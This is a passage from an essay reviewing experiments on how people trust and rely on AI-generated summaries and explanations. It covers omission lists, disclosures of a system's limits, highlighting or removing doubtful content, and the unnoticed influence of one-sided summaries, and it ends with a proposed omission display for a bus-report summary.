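Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons why people trusted the model less but didn't edit its text more. Learning a crowded new interface may have taken time away from editing. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, each answer took about 90 seconds to arrive, and over half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". People may also have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, even while they trusted the model less. Another possibility is that the display made some people more cautious and others less, and the effects cancelled out. The researchers also argue that people fall back on quick judgements when checking takes effort,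 and that these participants got no feedback on whether their edits had improved the text.

Lack of time seems the most convincing of these reasons because participants raised it themselves, but the design of the experiment may also have contributed. PaperTrail showed what was missing from the answers to people's questions, not from the draft they were editing, so they had to work out whether the draft had the same gap. The measure of reliance also barely changes after the kind of edit that a list of omissions should prompt. If someone adds a missing finding in ten content words to a draft of 150, reliance is still 1 − 10/160, or 0.94. Someone who rewrites half the sentences for style would score much lower without adding any facts.

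The sample was small too. The confidence interval for the fall in trust runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 points, so the true effect could be slight or large. Judging by the published spread of scores, the reliance estimate is probably uncertain by around 0.1 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in editing. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the interface. That rule is sensible, but it removed some of the people who were probably relying on the draft most.

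Nobody scored the edited texts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the lower trust was more appropriate. Red cards could make people suspicious of good and bad summaries alike. Suppose a list of omissions in the forty-summary example reduced acceptance from 14 to 10 of the 20 good summaries and from 10 to 6 of the 20 bad ones. Discrimination would still be 50% − 30% = 20 points, and people would still make 24 correct judgements, accepting 10 good summaries and rejecting 14 bad ones. Like explanation A, the list would change how much people trusted the summaries without improving their judgement, but it would lower trust rather than raise it.

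A list of omissions also depends on the quality of the extracted claims. In tests, PaperTrail's extraction method recovered 62% of the reference claims in one collection and 88% in another. The 62% figure partly reflects faults in the reference claims, which another language model had written. Still, any claim that the method missed would be absent from the red cards, and the coverage bar would overstate coverage.

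### Telling people about a system's limits

Telling users about a summariser's weaknesses takes much less work than checking each summary for omissions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 418 people in the UK, using a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or not. This task is very different from summarising a report, but most of the participants, like the councillor, couldn't easily tell whether the output was right.

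Five groups received different information before they started. The first saw no examples of the program's predictions, the second saw two confident predictions, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned about a weakness: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the prediction a lot. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these ratings with several measures of the program's actual performance.

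The warning was the only disclosure with any sign of a benefit. The group that received it differed significantly in calibration from the group with no examples in three of six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues count this as partial support for their prediction that disclosing limits would work best, but they call the differences inconsistent. The two groups also differed on a general questionnaire about trust in the system, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand. Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no detectable difference.

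The researchers also conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered much more than what they had been told. Which of five sets of 15 predictions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the information added about 3%. But much of this contrast may come from the way calibration is calculated. Suppose the program is right 70% of the time in one set and 50% in another, and everybody gives every prediction a trust rating of 70. People who saw the first set are then perfectly calibrated and people who saw the second are 20 points too trusting, so the sets explain all the variation even though everybody gave the same ratings. In the raw trust ratings, the two effects were nearly the same size, with the sets explaining 6.4% of the variation and the information another 5.4%.

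People didn't become better calibrated over the 15 predictions, but they never learned which ones were right. Users of a summariser usually don't get that feedback either. If the councillor never hears about the complaints, she won't learn that the summariser tends to miss such things, even after a year of reading its summaries.

Participants also struggled to separate the three questions. Ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy at 0.91, and trust and estimated accuracy at 0.87. People may reasonably trust a single prediction about as much as they expect it to be right. But an experimenter who asks the councillor both "Do you trust this selection?" and "How likely is it to be a good one?" may get the same answer twice and mistake it for two pieces of evidence.

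The warning about photographs also didn't identify which of the 15 predictions to doubt. "This summary may miss important information" has the same problem because it's true of every summary. If it worked, it would lower trust in all of them, which could reduce overconfidence but wouldn't help users tell good selections from bad ones. "This summariser often misses findings in the middle of long reports" would be more useful, if somebody had checked it, because the councillor would know which reports to worry about and where to look in them.

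### Marking doubtful passages or removing them

A system that can estimate which of its statements are doubtful could mark or remove them. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared these options with 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Participants imagined they were journalists writing about people they had never heard of, using biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could check the person's Wikipedia page.

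| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Rated completeness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 78% | 58% | 3.45 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% | 3.39 |
| Reliable parts highlighted in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% | 3.61 |
| Doubtful parts removed, with "[..]" in their place | 3.87 | 86% | 59% | 3.07 |
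| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% | 3.43 |

People trusted the system most when it removed the doubtful parts or made them vague. They also judged more statements correctly than people who saw the doubtful parts highlighted, though not significantly more than people who saw unmarked text. Highlighting produced the lowest share of correct judgements, even though it pointed out the errors. Perhaps some readers took the orange highlighting for emphasis, or felt less need to open Wikipedia because the system seemed to have done the checking. However, how often people opened Wikipedia didn't differ significantly.

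The higher trust was justified, because the text was more accurate without the errors. But this doesn't show that people became better at telling good output from bad, since the system had removed the bad output for them. The system could do this because human annotators had already labelled every fact as right or wrong. Do and Geyer warn that a real system would sometimes hide true content.

A summariser that removes doubtful content leaves out more of the source. Suppose the complaints in the bus report came from a small survey and the summariser marked them as doubtful. If it removed them, the councillor might trust the cleaner summary more, even though it was less useful to her. Describing the complaints vaguely would do less damage. "Some passengers raised concerns about access" would lose the detail, but she could ask what the concerns were.

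The completeness ratings suggest that people easily overlook a gap even when it is marked. The biographies with "[..]" had lost a large share of their facts, but people rated them only slightly less complete than the unmarked ones, and the difference wasn't significant. Do and Geyer think this may be because participants didn't know the people in the biographies and so couldn't tell whether anything important was missing. The councillor hasn't read the report, so a note such as "six findings omitted" might not worry her much either unless she is told what they were.

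### Influence that people don't report

PaperTrail changed how much people said they trusted a model without measurably changing what they did. A summary can also change people's views while their stated trust stays the same. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of these results, written to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

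This experiment is closer to testing content selection than most experiments on trust, because its two kinds of summary selected different content from the same results. On a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable after a summary of the benefits than with no summary, and 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of the harms. But people's trust in the summary's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle moved attitudes slightly further in the direction the summary favoured, again with no significant difference in trust.

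People may have answered the question about trust sensibly, since every statement in a one-sided summary can be accurate. Asking about trust therefore doesn't reveal a biased selection. The summary influenced people even though the omitted results were on the same page. However, those results weren't labelled as omissions, and participants couldn't click on them.

People who trusted AI more in general were more strongly influenced on several of the measures. Xu and colleagues couldn't compare trust with and without a summary, because people who saw no summary had nothing to rate. Their results show only that different selections and positions can affect attitudes differently without a matching difference in stated trust.

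In *First Impressions*, 278 people rated four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They read a product's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements, so "easy to set up" became "hard to set up". They asked for a rating after each step and used the change in rating to measure the influence of what the person had just read.

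The summaries shifted ratings by an average of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Summaries had much more influence when people read them before the reviews. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second, and they could overturn a first impression from a summary.

Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their rating more than the reviews in about 27 to 28%. The researchers call this unrecognised reliance. The comparison was exploratory, and helpfulness and influence can differ without anyone being mistaken, since a review that confirms what a reader already thinks may be helpful without changing their rating. The figures are also not quite consistent. The paper reports nearly the same percentage for cases in which people credited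 the reviews although the summary had changed their rating more, which would mean that people never recognised a summary's greater influence. The summaries were more influential than people's rankings suggested, but "about twice as often" is only approximate.

People noticed when the summary and the reviews contradicted each other, but most still said they had enough information. They said so in 80.6% of cases with a contradiction, compared with 89.3% when the two agreed. Two conflicting bus summaries might likewise make the councillor only slightly more likely to open the report.

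How much people say they trust a summary is a poor guide to how much it influences them, so an experimenter testing a display of omissions would have to record how the councillor would vote after reading the summary, and again after reading the omitted findings.

### Two versions for the bus summary

The original explanation gives a reason and mentions only what the summary includes:

> I included the rise in ridership because it is the report's most important finding.

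A version built on the results above could appear before the summary and mention no reasons at all:

> This summary covers four of the report's ten findings. It leaves out the drop in cars parked in the town centre (page 17), longer shifts for drivers (page 22), delays on Sunday evenings (page 26), complaints from disabled passengers about access (page 30), new uniforms for twelve drivers (page 41) and the cost of repainting bus stops (page 44). This summariser often misses important findings in the middle of long reports, which here means roughly pages 15 to 35. The cost of the scheme needs checking because the report gives two different figures (pages 9 and 38). You can select any finding to read the original passage or add it to the summary.

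This version is untested, and each part of it goes beyond the evidence. The list names the omissions because people hardly reacted to a bare "[..]". It comes first because early information had more influence in the placement experiments, although those tested the position of whole summaries, not lists. It opens the report's own words because customers' reviews could correct an impression created by an AI summary. The warning about page numbers shows the councillor where to look, and the note about costs shows her what to check, which orange highlighting didn't do. The last line gives her a way to act on her doubts, because the researchers who used PaperTrail had doubts but mostly left the text alone.

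A designer could fit six omissions on a screen but would have to rank or group sixty. The list could also be wrong. If the program that extracts the findings had missed the complaints, the councillor would see five harmless omissions and might reasonably conclude that the summary contained everything she needed. She could then be more confident in a bad selection than if she had seen the original explanation.

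A fair test of this version should therefore include some summaries whose content was badly selected and whose lists don't mention the most important omission. If people accepted those summaries more often than with the original explanation, the harm might outweigh the benefit of the accurate lists, depending on how often a real program left the most important omission off its list.
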